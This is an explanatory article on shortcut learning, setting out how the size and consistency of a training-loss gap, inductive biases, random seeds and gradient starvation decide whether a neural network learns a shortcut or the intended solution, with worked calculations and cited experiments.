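# How large a training-loss advantage decides which solution a neural network learns

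## What a loss gap between two solutions is

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training sets those numbers using examples. There is usually more than one way to get the examples right. For example, a network might have to sort photographs, half of cows and half of camels. In 99 of every 100 training pictures, the cow stands on grass or the camel on sand, and in the remaining one the backgrounds are swapped. The network can learn to judge by the animal, as its designer intends, or by the background, which is easier to pick up but gives the wrong answer for 1% of the pictures. The animal is therefore a slightly better guide on the training pictures. Whether the trained network uses it depends in part on how large that advantage is and how regularly it shows up.

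A *solution* is a way of computing outputs from inputs that a network can learn. A network that identifies a cow by the animal itself has learned the *intended solution*, which keeps working outside the training data. A network that relies on the background has learned a *shortcut*, which works on most training examples but fails when circumstances change, such as when the cow is on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) named the phenomenon and placed shortcuts in a series of nested sets. The largest set contains every rule a network could follow. Inside it are the rules that fit the training data, then those that also work on new data from the same source, and finally those that still work when the source changes, a set that excludes shortcuts.

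In their simplest demonstration, a network was trained to tell stars from moons using pictures in which every star sat in the top right or bottom left corner and every moon in one of the other two. The network learned to classify them by position. Shape, position and even the number of white pixels all solved the task, so no training picture counted against using position. Among the cow pictures, however, one in a hundred is a *counterexample*, a training example that the intended solution gets right and the shortcut gets wrong. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset of this kind, Waterbirds, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by pasting photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. Overall, according to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of the birds in each class appear on the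 matching background.

### Loss, and the procedure that lowers it

For each picture, the network outputs a probability for "cow" and one for "camel". The *cross-entropy* loss on that picture is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label, measured in nats. The loss is 0 if that probability is 100%, 0.69 if it is 50%, and 4.6 if it is 1%. The *training loss* is the average of this loss over all training examples.

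*Gradient descent* lowers this average in small steps. Each step calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves all the weights in the direction that lowers it. The *learning rate* sets the size of the step. Using the whole dataset for every step would be slow, so in practice each step uses a *minibatch*, a small random sample of examples, which gives a noisy estimate of the true direction. *Weight decay* is often added to shrink all weights by a small proportion at each step. In plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to adding a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, so training lowers a combination of loss and weight size.

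A *random seed* is the number that determines the random parts of a training run, mainly the initial weights and the order of the examples. A *circuit* is the part of a network's weights that carries out one solution. A network can contain circuits for several solutions at once, and *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes them as competing for limited capacity.

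### Frequency times cost

The *loss gap* between two solutions is the difference in their average training loss. Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples are counterexamples, that the shortcut loses on average $c$ nats more than the intended solution on each of them, and that it loses $d$ nats more on each of the other examples. Then

$$\text{gap} = \varepsilon\, c + (1-\varepsilon)\, d.$$

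When the two solutions do equally well on ordinary examples, $d$ is zero and the gap is the share of counterexamples times the extra loss on each.

The cost $c$ depends on how confident the shortcut is. A network that was completely certain of whatever the background suggested would suffer an infinite loss on the first cow in a desert. If it uses only the background, and the background misleads equally often for cows and for camels, the best it can do is to put a probability of exactly 99% on the label that the background suggests. It then loses 4.6 nats on each counterexample and 0.01 on each ordinary picture, which comes to

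$$0.01 \times 4.61 + 0.99 \times 0.010 \approx 0.056 \text{ nats.}$$

No predictor that relies on the background alone can reach a lower loss, but the intended solution's loss approaches zero as its predictions become more confident. The same calculation for other shortcuts gives these values.

| Shortcut correct on | Loss on each counterexample | Loss on each other example | Lowest possible average |
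|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3.00 | 0.051 | 0.199 |
| 99% | 4.61 | 0.010 | 0.056 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 0.001 | 0.0079 |

Making counterexamples ten times rarer, from 1% to 0.1%, shrinks the gap only about sevenfold, because the network can be more confident in the shortcut, which raises its loss on each remaining counterexample. These gaps are minimum values, and overconfidence makes them larger. For example, a background-only network with 99.9% confidence in a shortcut that is right 99% of the time has an average loss of 0.070.

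A network that guesses has a loss of 0.69 nats. The 99% shortcut alone removes 92% of that loss and the 99.9% shortcut removes almost 99%, so a network that has learned either one has little loss left for the intended solution to remove. This remaining loss is a floor only while the network uses only the background, and a network that also memorises the exceptions can go below it.

Real labels contain errors, so even the intended solution cannot reach zero loss. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard decomposition of cross-entropy into the labels' own unpredictability, which is the same for every solution, and an excess that depends on the solution. The first part cancels when one solution's loss is subtracted from the other's, so the loss gap is the difference between their excesses.

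### Size and consistency

An average gap of 0.056 nats could come from 0.056 nats on every picture, or from 5.6 nats on one picture in a hundred and nothing on the rest. These gaps are the same size but differ greatly in *consistency*, meaning how regularly the lower-loss solution comes out ahead across examples, batches and stages of training. If 1% of pictures are counterexamples, 72% of minibatches of 32 pictures contain none. If 0.1% are, 97% contain none. In those steps the data do not favour the animal over the background, and strengthening the network's reliance on either one lowers the loss.

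One solution can also have lower loss on some examples and higher loss on others, so that the differences partly or fully cancel in the average. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, trained language models of 14 million to 472 million weights and tracked the loss on each token, the word or piece of a word that such a model predicts. Their measure of cancellation is 0 when the loss on every token moves in the same direction and approaches 1 when improvements and deteriorations balance. Early in training it rose from 0.5 to 0.95. At 0.5, three quarters of the total change in loss is improvement and one quarter is deterioration, while at 0.95 the split is 52.5% to 47.5%. They compared one model at two moments rather than two rival solutions, but differences between solutions can cancel in the same way. A small average gap may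 therefore be what remains of large differences in both directions, and the solution with the lower average loss can still do much worse on many individual examples.

An average loss also hides timing. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reports a network trained on 64 small tasks of differing frequency. Each task was to determine whether two particular input bits have an odd or even sum. The loss on each task collapsed suddenly, at a different time, while the weighted mean loss fell smoothly. The mean alone would not have shown when, or on which examples, a better solution became available.

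The loss gap between two solutions may have one sign when both are partly learned and the opposite sign when both are finished. A crude detector of green and yellow lowers the loss from the first steps, while a partly learned hump detector may do no better than guessing. The color shortcut can therefore have the lower loss until the hump detector becomes good. Some solutions appear and later fade while the overall loss keeps falling.

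### Preference as a share of runs

A single training run shows only the solution reached with that seed, and another seed can lead to a drastically different one. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, varying only the initial weights of the final classifying layer and the order of the examples. On the ordinary test, all 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The runs were also tested on sentence pairs with subject and object swapped ("the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor), where a shortcut that only checks for shared words fails. On these pairs, scores ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

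The order of the training data alone can be enough to change which solution a network learns. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) trained networks to judge whether two shapes are the same, starting every run from identical pretrained weights so that only the batches differed. In the two setups that generalised best, one or two of the five runs still did far worse than the others on all three sets of unfamiliar pictures.

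A *reliable preference* therefore means that the same solution emerges in nearly all runs that differ only in random seed. Small samples are weak evidence for it. If a quarter of all runs reached the other solution, ten runs would still all reach the same one about 6% of the time. A hundred runs with the same solution are much stronger evidence, because that result would be unlikely even if only 3% of all runs reached the other one.

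The share of runs that learn a given solution is also the right quantity to plot against the size of a gap. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) reset the top of a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with 80 different seeds and continued training it on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. With 5% questions, most runs failed to learn the answer format. With 10%, the runs split into two clusters, one that had learned it and one that had not. Above 20%, all 80 had learned it. The experiment varied the share of relevant data and did not measure a loss gap, but a threshold for a gap would plausibly look similar. There would be a middle range where chance decides which solution a run learns, but each run still clearly learns one or the other.

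### Why the lowest loss does not settle the matter

If training always found the weights with the lowest loss, any gap above zero would be enough. It does not, for several reasons.

Training can stop before the loss reaches its minimum. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped ordinary training on Waterbirds early, the network classified 86.2% of its training pictures correctly, but only 7.1% of those in its worst group. When trained to the end, it classified every training picture correctly. Its accuracy on new pictures was then 97.3% on average but only 60.0% in the worst group, so reaching the minimum of the training loss had not made it reliable on birds pictured outside their usual habitat. A strong enough weight penalty also changes what the minimum is. With a penalty ten thousand times the usual one, the fully trained network classified only 35.7% of the training pictures in its worst group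 correctly.

The solution a network learns also depends on where training starts, because each step depends only on the slope at the current weights. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained small transformers, the network design behind current language models, to sort 16 numbers. Every run reached nearly zero loss by one of two methods. Some networks relied on only one of their two attention layers, the parts that look up other positions in the input, and others needed both. In the baseline setup, 26 of 100 seeds led to the two-layer method. All 100 did when the scale of the second layer's initial weights was raised from 0.010 to 0.013, and none did when the first layer's was raised to 0.012. These slight changes decided which method the networks learned, while the loss could hardly have done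 so because it was nearly zero for both. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) likewise finds that which of three competing circuits a network learns for one task depends on the initial weights.

Training is also noisy. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) says that even with a suitably small learning rate, minibatch training settles only in the neighbourhood of a local minimum. A loss gap that is small compared with the fluctuations in loss there may have little influence. Noise can also favour certain solutions. Quintin's survey of research on the forum LessWrong includes work in which gradient noise moved networks toward flatter regions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, even when this meant a higher training loss. This is an example of an *inductive bias*, a tendency of a training process to find some solutions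 rather than others for reasons other than their loss.

Such biases can outweigh loss gaps larger than those in the cow example. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, how often it points to the correct training label, from its *availability*, how easily a network can extract and use it. They made artificial data in which one feature was right 90% of the time and another 85%, and amplified the less predictive one 64-fold in the input. Networks with hidden layers relied on the less predictive feature more than the statistically best classifier would. A predictor that used only the sign of this feature would have a loss about 0.1 nats higher than one that used only the sign of the other, a gap nearly twice the 0.056 nats of the cow pictures.

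Marty and colleagues offer a way to measure such a bias. They treat the network as if it were compressing its training data, where the compressed length is the length of the solution's description plus the excess loss on every example. Their theory predicts that the network will learn the longer solution when the number of examples times the loss gap exceeds the difference in description length. If, hypothetically, the animal detector needs 1,000 bits more than the background detector, a gap of 0.056 nats (0.081 bits) makes up the difference after about 12,400 pictures, and a gap of 0.0079 nats does so after about 88,000. They tested this on altered pictures of handwritten digits, and across their setups the dataset size at which the theory predicted a switch correlated at 0.976 with the size at which trained networks switched. However, the networks switched gradually, while the theory predicts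 an abrupt change.

### Easier does not mean worse

The easier solution can be worse or better, depending on the task. It was worse in the cow example and in the sorting networks of Gatmiry and colleagues, where networks that used one attention layer failed on longer lists and those that used both did not. But when the task was to find the smallest number in a list, the one-layer method worked better on longer lists.

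The loss gap can also favour the wrong solution. In one setup, Marty and colleagues stamped the digit pictures with small watermarks that predicted the label better than the digit's shape did, but only for a network that had memorised a whole bank of patterns. This made shape the easier solution as well as the intended one. Networks trained on a moderate amount of data relied on shape, but with more data they relied on the watermarks instead, which would be useless on pictures from any other source.

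## Which solution is learned when the losses are equal

Without the swapped backgrounds in the cow pictures, every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. The animal and the background then predict the label equally well, so the network can bring the training loss close to zero using either one, and the loss gap between them is zero. The network still learns to rely on one of them, or on a blend of the two. Whatever decides the choice here is also what a loss gap has to overcome when there is one, so the zero-gap case serves as a control.

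### Strong preferences

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) has the cleanest version of this control. Each artificial example is a list of 50 numbers, any one of which is enough to determine the label. One number is easy to use because it is positive for one class and negative for the other. The other 49 are harder to use because their values fall into five bands that alternate between the classes, so a network needs four thresholds instead of one.

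Researchers tested which numbers a trained network used by shuffling some of them across examples and checking whether its predictions got worse. Shuffling the easy number reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 hard numbers changed neither its accuracy nor its confidence. The results were the same with 249 hard numbers and one easy one. Yet networks trained without the easy number learned the hard ones and classified every example correctly. The same preference appeared with images. When a handwritten 0 always appeared above a car and a 1 above a truck, networks used the digit and ignored the vehicle, although one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

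The losses in the artificial task were not quite equal. A classifier that combined all 50 numbers would separate the classes by a wider margin, which generally means a lower loss for weights of the same size. The networks used only one number, even though using all 50 would, if anything, have given a slightly lower loss.

With more than two cues, the networks' preferences form a ranking. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained networks on drawings of simple shapes in which each of three classes had its own color, shape, size and orientation. They then tested the networks on drawings that combined these features differently. Three quite different types of network all relied on color, consistently across ten random initializations. Two of the three scored 33% on every other cue, the score expected of a network that uses only color. When color no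 longer determined the label, the networks relied on size instead. On photographs of faces, networks relied most on ethnicity, then on gender, and least on age, though none of these cues dominated as color had in the drawings.

Language models have milder preferences. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, a model with the same architecture but different pretraining, on questions that several shortcuts answered equally well. When the task was to find the answer in a passage, the models could look in the first sentence, look in the sentence that shared the longest run of words with the question, or pick the only phrase of the right type, such as the only date. They favored the first sentence. When the task was to choose among four options, they first favored the option that shared the most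 words with the passage, but later favored options containing a particular word that was common in correct answers. This may be because a pretrained model can already detect shared words but needs hundreds of steps to learn a quirk of one dataset. The models also learned mixtures of shortcuts, since when the answer was not in the first sentence, they did better if one of the other shortcuts still worked.

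### Volume in parameter space

One explanation for such preferences is that some solutions occupy a larger region of the space of possible weight settings, which has one dimension per weight. A solution that needs only a few weights to be precise lets the others vary, so more of the space implements it. If training ends more or less at random among the settings that fit the data, it will usually end in the largest region.

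Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, state the strongest form of this idea, which they consider probably false for real networks. In this form, training ends at weights $\theta$ with probability

$$P(\theta) \propto \rho(\theta)\, e^{-L(\theta)},$$

where $\rho$ is a starting distribution over the weights, related to how they are initialized, and $L$ is the loss, here summed over the training examples. This is Bayesian sampling. If two solutions have the same loss, the exponential factor cancels, and the odds between them are the ratio of their volumes, as measured by $\rho$.

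Scimeca and colleagues found several signs that the preferred cues take up more of the space of possible weights. They searched for the smallest network of one type that could learn each cue. Color took 1,200 weights, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while 273,000 were not enough for orientation. They also took networks that relied on one cue, displaced their weights and retrained them on the ambiguous drawings. Networks that had relied on color returned to it even after large displacements, and the others relied more on color the further their weights were moved. Networks that had relied on shape kept doing so at larger displacements than those that had relied on size, although ordinary training favored size over shape, so the rankings from this test and from ordinary training agree only roughly.

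Shinoda and colleagues plotted the loss around each shortcut and found it flatter and deeper around the preferred ones. Flatness suggests a large volume, but the plots are weak evidence of this because they vary the weights in only two random directions out of many millions. They also estimated each shortcut's description length by training a model on a growing share of examples that only that shortcut could solve, and adding up the bits it took to encode each next batch of answers with the model.

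| Dataset | Shortcut | BERT (kilobits) | RoBERTa (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | First sentence | 4.65 | 4.22 |
| SQuAD | Matching words | 4.94 | 3.73 |
| SQuAD | Answer type | 5.75 | 4.52 |
| NaturalQuestions | First sentence | 6.28 | 5.37 |
| NaturalQuestions | Matching words | 12.24 | 9.08 |
| NaturalQuestions | Answer type | 11.76 | 8.83 |
| RACE | Telltale word | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| RACE | Shared words | 4.16 | 3.55 |
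| ReClor | Telltale word | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| ReClor | Shared words | 0.55 | 0.52 |

The preferred shortcut has the shortest description in every case except RoBERTa on SQuAD. But description length is low whenever a model learns quickly from few examples, so this result is partly another way of saying that models prefer what they learn easily.

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) is the most direct test of the volume argument. They trained a network a million times to tell even from odd handwritten digits, stopping each run once it classified all 10,000 training images correctly, and recorded how it labeled 100 test images. About $10^{30}$ labelings of those images are possible, all compatible with a perfect training score. They compared how often training produced each labeling with how often randomly sampled weights would produce it, counting only weights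 that also classify every training image correctly. For the common labelings, the two frequencies typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The 913 labelings that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7% of the training runs. Chiang and colleagues, whose work Scherlis and Belrose describe, replaced gradient-based training with drawing random weights until a set fit the training data. On very simple tasks, the resulting networks generalized about as well as trained ones.

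It is less clear how far this extends to the choice between a shortcut and an intended solution. Mingard and colleagues treat two networks as the same if they give the same labels to 100 ordinary test images, but a shortcut and an intended solution can agree on all 100 and differ only on unusual images. Their figures for random sampling also use an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

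There are theoretical objections too. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), gradient descent would sample in the Bayesian way if its noise were equally strong in all directions, constant throughout training and of the right overall strength. Scherlis and Belrose add that even an algorithm designed to sample this way would need unrealistically long training. They find it more plausible that volume determines which of several separate low-loss regions training reaches than which point it reaches within a region.

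A further difficulty is that RoBERTa did better than BERT on questions where all three shortcuts failed. The two models share an architecture, so a given solution should take up about the same fraction of weight space in both. Shinoda and colleagues conclude that the starting weights also matter. Fine-tuning searches only near the pretrained weights, where a solution's share of the volume may be quite different from its share of the whole space.

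The argument also has trouble explaining why training runs fairly often split evenly between two quite different solutions. Scherlis and Belrose estimate that random weights would match the small language model Pythia 31M, to within 0.01 nats, with a probability of one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. If the exponents for two solutions differed by just a thousandth of a percent, one solution would have $10^{3600}$ times the volume of the other. Sampling purely by volume should therefore produce the same solution in practically every run, and an even split should be a rare coincidence.

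### When the seed decides

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many predictors that do equally well on new data from the same source. The paper distinguishes this from cases where a shortcut predicts better on the training data, so the wrong solution has a lower loss.

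One of their examples uses a standard epidemic model instead of a neural network. Infections at first grow exponentially at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is how long a person stays infectious. Only this difference can be estimated from early case counts, so a fast-spreading disease with short infections fits them as well as a slower one with long infections. Gradient descent finds one of the many pairs of $\beta$ and $D$ that fit, and which one it finds depends on the starting value of $D$. The resulting forecasts of the peak can differ by orders of magnitude.

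Neural networks behave similarly. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Across seeds, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones, and a network's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones. They also fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to rate how similar two sentences are, using five separately pretrained models and 20 seeds for each. All did about equally well on the task but differed in how closely they associated occupations with men or women. The correlation between these associations and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed affected it.

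In McCoy and colleagues' hundred BERT runs, the random seed greatly affected scores on some kinds of sentences but not others. They tested the networks on HANS, a set of sentence pairs where shortcuts fail. Scores ranged from 4% to 76% on pairs such as "the judge behind the manager saw the doctors", which does not imply "the doctors saw the manager". But no run scored above 4% on passive sentences, such as "the senators were helped by the managers", which does not imply that the senators helped the managers. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many local minima that are equally attractive to a learner with weak biases, so small random differences determine which one a run reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues later found that the runs that did better on such pairs and those that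 failed lie in separate low-loss regions.

Some of the variation between seeds arises because test sets are finite. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT. The smaller model's test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but this would be an estimated 0.21 points on unlimited test data. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. A range of 4% to 76% is far too wide to be explained by finite test sets.

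Whether the seed matters can depend on the architecture. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to judge whether strings of brackets are valid. A network could fit the training data perfectly with a counting rule, which checks only that there are as many closing brackets as opening ones, or with a rule that also checks that they are properly nested. All 60 one-layer networks trained with weight decay learned the counting rule. Of the 90 three-layer networks, 20 learned the counting rule, 13 rejected at least 90% of the badly nested strings, and the rest fell in between. The seed does not explain all of this variation, because the 90 networks also differed in weight decay and in the number of attention heads, though the number of heads had no detectable effect. In an earlier experiment cited by McCoy and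 colleagues, six types of network were each trained 100 times on data that fitted two rules. Some types followed the same rule in every run, while for others the rule varied between runs.

### How large a gap each case calls for

With no loss gap, then, the choice can be systematic or a lottery. A simple model shows why this matters for the size of gap needed. Suppose that each run leans toward the shortcut by some amount, measured as the loss gap that would just cancel it. Across seeds, this lean has an average $b$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and follows a bell curve. A gap $g$ in favor of the intended solution then produces that solution in a share

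$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{g-b}{\sigma}\right)$$

of runs, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In an even lottery, $b$ is zero. Any gap shifts the odds somewhat, and a gap of $2\sigma$ gives the intended solution in about 98% of runs. With a strong bias of $b = 5\sigma$, the same gap gives it in about 0.1% of runs, and 98% requires a gap of $7\sigma$. An experimenter who tried only small gaps would see no effect at all and might conclude that loss does not matter.

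Even if runs split evenly between the solutions at zero gap, a tiny gap may not be enough to decide which one is learned, because $\sigma$ may be large. It was easy to change which solution the sorting networks of Gatmiry and colleagues learned, at least by slightly changing their initial weights. If the seed instead fixes a run's solution early in training, a small gap may take effect too late to change it.

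Adding counterexamples is the obvious way to create a gap. Shinoda and colleagues did this separately for each shortcut, raising the share of counterexamples until BERT did equally well on questions where the shortcut worked and questions where it failed. The first-sentence shortcut needed about 70% counterexamples, the telltale word 80% and shared words 90%. For the other two shortcuts, almost no share was enough. Surprisingly, the shortcuts that were easier to learn needed fewer counterexamples. One possible reason is that an easy cue is also easy to use in reverse. When most answers lie outside the first sentence, a model can learn to avoid that sentence. This lowers its score on the questions where the shortcut works, so equal scores don't prove that a model has learned the intended solution.

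Shah and colleagues tested a strong bias more harshly by making the easy number uninformative in 10% of examples. It could then predict at most 95% of labels, while each of the harder numbers still predicted all of them. A network that used only the easy number and guessed on the uninformative examples would have a loss of 0.69 nats on each of those, or 0.069 averaged over all examples. This gap is somewhat larger than the 0.056 nats for the original cow pictures, but the networks still ignored the harder numbers. They reached 98% to 99.9% accuracy on the training data by memorizing, and about 95% on new examples. Quintin reports seeing no switch to the better feature after training such networks for 2.5 million steps with weight decay.

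## How the faster-learned solution weakens the signal for the other

Gradient descent learns only from errors. A solution that a network learns early removes most of the errors on the training data, including those from which it would have learned a slower solution. This is probably part of why Shah and colleagues' networks ignored 49 reliable numbers and relied on one that carried no information in a tenth of the examples.

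### Growth from a weak start

Suppose a network has two pathways from the picture to the output, one for the background and one for the animal. Each pathway multiplies its feature by a weight $w$ and then by a second weight $a$, so its strength is the product $u = aw$. Changing one weight affects the output in proportion to the other, so the gradient for $w$ is proportional to $a$ and vice versa. Both weights are small at the start of training, so both gradients are small too.

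The gradients are also proportional to the correlation $s$ between the feature and the remaining error, meaning how strongly and regularly the feature points in the direction in which the output still has to move. If the two weights are equal, and the unit of time absorbs the learning rate and other constants, the pathway grows as

$$\frac{du}{dt} = s\,u.$$

While $s$ stays constant, the solution is $u(t) = u_0 e^{st}$, and growing from $u_0$ to $u_1$ takes

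$$t = \frac{\ln(u_1/u_0)}{s}.$$

A pathway takes about 7 units of time to grow from 0.001 to 1 if $s = 1$, and about 690 if $s = 0.01$. By the time the faster pathway reaches 1, the slower one has grown only to 0.00107.

Much smaller differences in $s$ also matter, because the growth compounds. If both pathways start at a strength of one thousandth, a pathway with half its competitor's correlation reaches only 0.03 by the time the competitor reaches 1, and one with 90% of the correlation reaches 0.5. If both start at one millionth, these values fall to 0.001 and 0.25, so smaller initial weights give the faster pathway a bigger lead.

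The animal predicts the label only slightly better than the background does. If each feature takes the value +1 or −1, the animal has a correlation of 1 with the label and the background has a correlation of 0.98. The background covers more of the picture, and its pathway will learn faster than the animal's if its signal is just over 2% stronger.

### How the error disappears

With cross-entropy loss, each picture contributes to the gradient in proportion to its error, here the probability that the network puts on the wrong label. An untrained network has an error of about 0.5 on every picture. Once it relies on the background with 99% confidence, the error is 0.01 on ordinary pictures and 0.99 on counterexamples. The animal points to the correct label in all of them, so the signal for the animal pathway is the average error:

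$$0.99 \times 0.01 + 0.01 \times 0.99 = 0.0198.$$

The signal $s$ has fallen from 0.5 at the start to 0.0198, which is 25 times smaller. Growing from 0.001 to 1 therefore takes about 350 units of time instead of about 14. Half of the remaining signal comes from the counterexamples, although they make up only 1% of the pictures.

The two terms have opposite signs for the background pathway and cancel at exactly this confidence, so the pathway stops growing there. Without counterexamples, the background pathway would keep growing, and both the error and the signal for the animal would keep shrinking. If the confidence depends on a single weight, the error eventually falls in proportion to $1/t$, and the equation for the animal pathway becomes roughly $du/dt = u/t$. The animal pathway then grows in proportion to time instead of exponentially, so becoming a thousand times stronger takes a thousand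 times as much training as the network has already had.

*When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) measured this imbalance in small models with one or two layers. When the shortcut worked for 90% of the training examples, counterexamples produced roughly 9 to 17 times as much gradient as the other examples. This is about what the calculation above suggests. A model with exactly 90% confidence in the shortcut has an error of 0.9 on a counterexample and 0.1 on any other example, a ratio of nine. Overconfidence makes the ratio larger.

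### Gradient starvation

Tachet, Pezeshki and colleagues coined the term *gradient starvation* for this effect in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). In their simplified setting, one feature appears in every example of a class and another appears in only some of them. As the network learns to detect the common feature, the gradient for the rarer one shrinks, so the network learns it more slowly.

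Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, turned this into a formal definition. They studied very wide networks, whose output is approximately a linear function of the weights, trained with cross-entropy and weight decay to distinguish two classes. Each feature has a strength $S$ in the data, and at the end of training the network has a response $z^*$ to it. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

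$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(S_1^2)} < 0,$$

so that strengthening feature 1 in the data leaves the trained network with a weaker response to feature 2. They proved that this happens when feature 1 is the stronger one and the two are coupled, meaning that the same examples carry both. If each example carried only one feature, the network would learn the two independently. Because $z^*$ describes the end of training, this is a lasting effect and not just a delay.

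An experiment demonstrated this effect on points in a plane that form two crescents, one for each class. When the crescents overlapped along the horizontal axis, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When a small shift left a narrow gap between them, so that a straight line could separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. The line passed very close to some of the points, but the training loss was nearly zero. The curved boundary did not return with longer training, weight decay, dropout, a different optimizer or other architectures.

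A penalty on the square of the network's outputs, called *spectral decoupling*, did get the network to use the vertical coordinate again. The penalty keeps the network from becoming so confident that the error vanishes, which leaves a signal for learning that coordinate. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because the penalty targets confidence and the neglected feature returns. Starvation can also be useful when the dominant feature works just as well on new data, because ignoring the weaker features keeps the network from fitting chance patterns in the training set.

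### A proof that the shortcut comes first

The theory of Pezeshki and colleagues treats the network as nearly linear in its weights. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, avoided this simplification by analyzing a two-layer network that learns its own features, with both layers trained together by minibatch gradient descent.

Each example in the task is a list of $d$ numbers, all +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two numbers are equal or different, a function called exclusive or (XOR). Neither number alone gives any information about the label, so the network has to combine them. The third number is a shortcut that matches the label in all but a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples, and the other numbers are random.

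The proof follows the weights through three phases:

1. In a very short opening phase, the weights that read the third number line up with the outgoing weights of their neurons, so that every neuron pushes the output the right way on most examples.
2. The shortcut weights then grow exponentially. The XOR weights also grow by a roughly constant factor per step, but they get a smaller initial push, by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$. For lists of 10,000 numbers, that is a factor of 100. Nothing suppresses XOR at this stage, and the shortcut just gets far ahead.
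3. Once the network is confident on most examples, the growth of the shortcut slows down. The growth of the XOR weights is now suppressed by a factor that shrinks exponentially with this confidence.

The theorem covers a training run of about $\log(d)/\eta$ steps, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Glasgow had shown that this many steps are enough to learn XOR without the shortcut. With the shortcut, the network's accuracy after these steps approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut works and 0% on counterexamples as $d$ grows.

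The result assumes that the initial weights are small, that each batch contains new examples and is considerably larger than $d$, and that the network's width lies within certain limits. Most importantly, $\lambda$ must be much smaller than $1/\log d$, so counterexamples become rarer as the lists get longer. The theorem therefore does not cover a fixed share of counterexamples, such as 1%. It also does not describe what happens after the last step.

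LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated ten-neuron networks on lists of 100 numbers, with fixed shares of counterexamples. XOR remained strongly suppressed in a run with 10% counterexamples, but when the share was large enough, several neurons began to learn it around step 500. This happened because the shortcut weights grew past the point where the gradients from ordinary examples and counterexamples balance, and then shrank, which weakened the suppression. Some neurons computed XOR while others kept using the shortcut.

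They also derived how long recovery takes in an idealized case with a single neuron. Suppose that the shortcut has reached its balance point and XOR starts with a small weight $w_0$. XOR then grows exponentially at the rate

$$R = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda},$$

and overtakes the shortcut after a time

$$\tau^* = \frac{1}{R}\,\ln\frac{\sqrt{\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}}}{w_0}.$$

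This has the same form as the growth time derived above. The factor $2\lambda(1-\lambda)$ is the average error that remains after the shortcut is learned, which is 0.0198 when 1% of examples are counterexamples. The logarithm in $R$ appears because XOR uses the same outgoing weight as the shortcut, and learning the shortcut has already made that weight large. The table shows the results for $w_0 = 0.001$, about the size of each initial weight in the simulations, and the loss gaps for a predictor that uses only the shortcut.

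| Counterexamples | Loss gap (nats) | Growth rate $R$ | Time until XOR overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.325 | 0.395 | 18 |
| 5% | 0.199 | 0.280 | 27 |
| 1% | 0.056 | 0.091 | 84 |
| 0.1% | 0.0079 | 0.014 | 571 |

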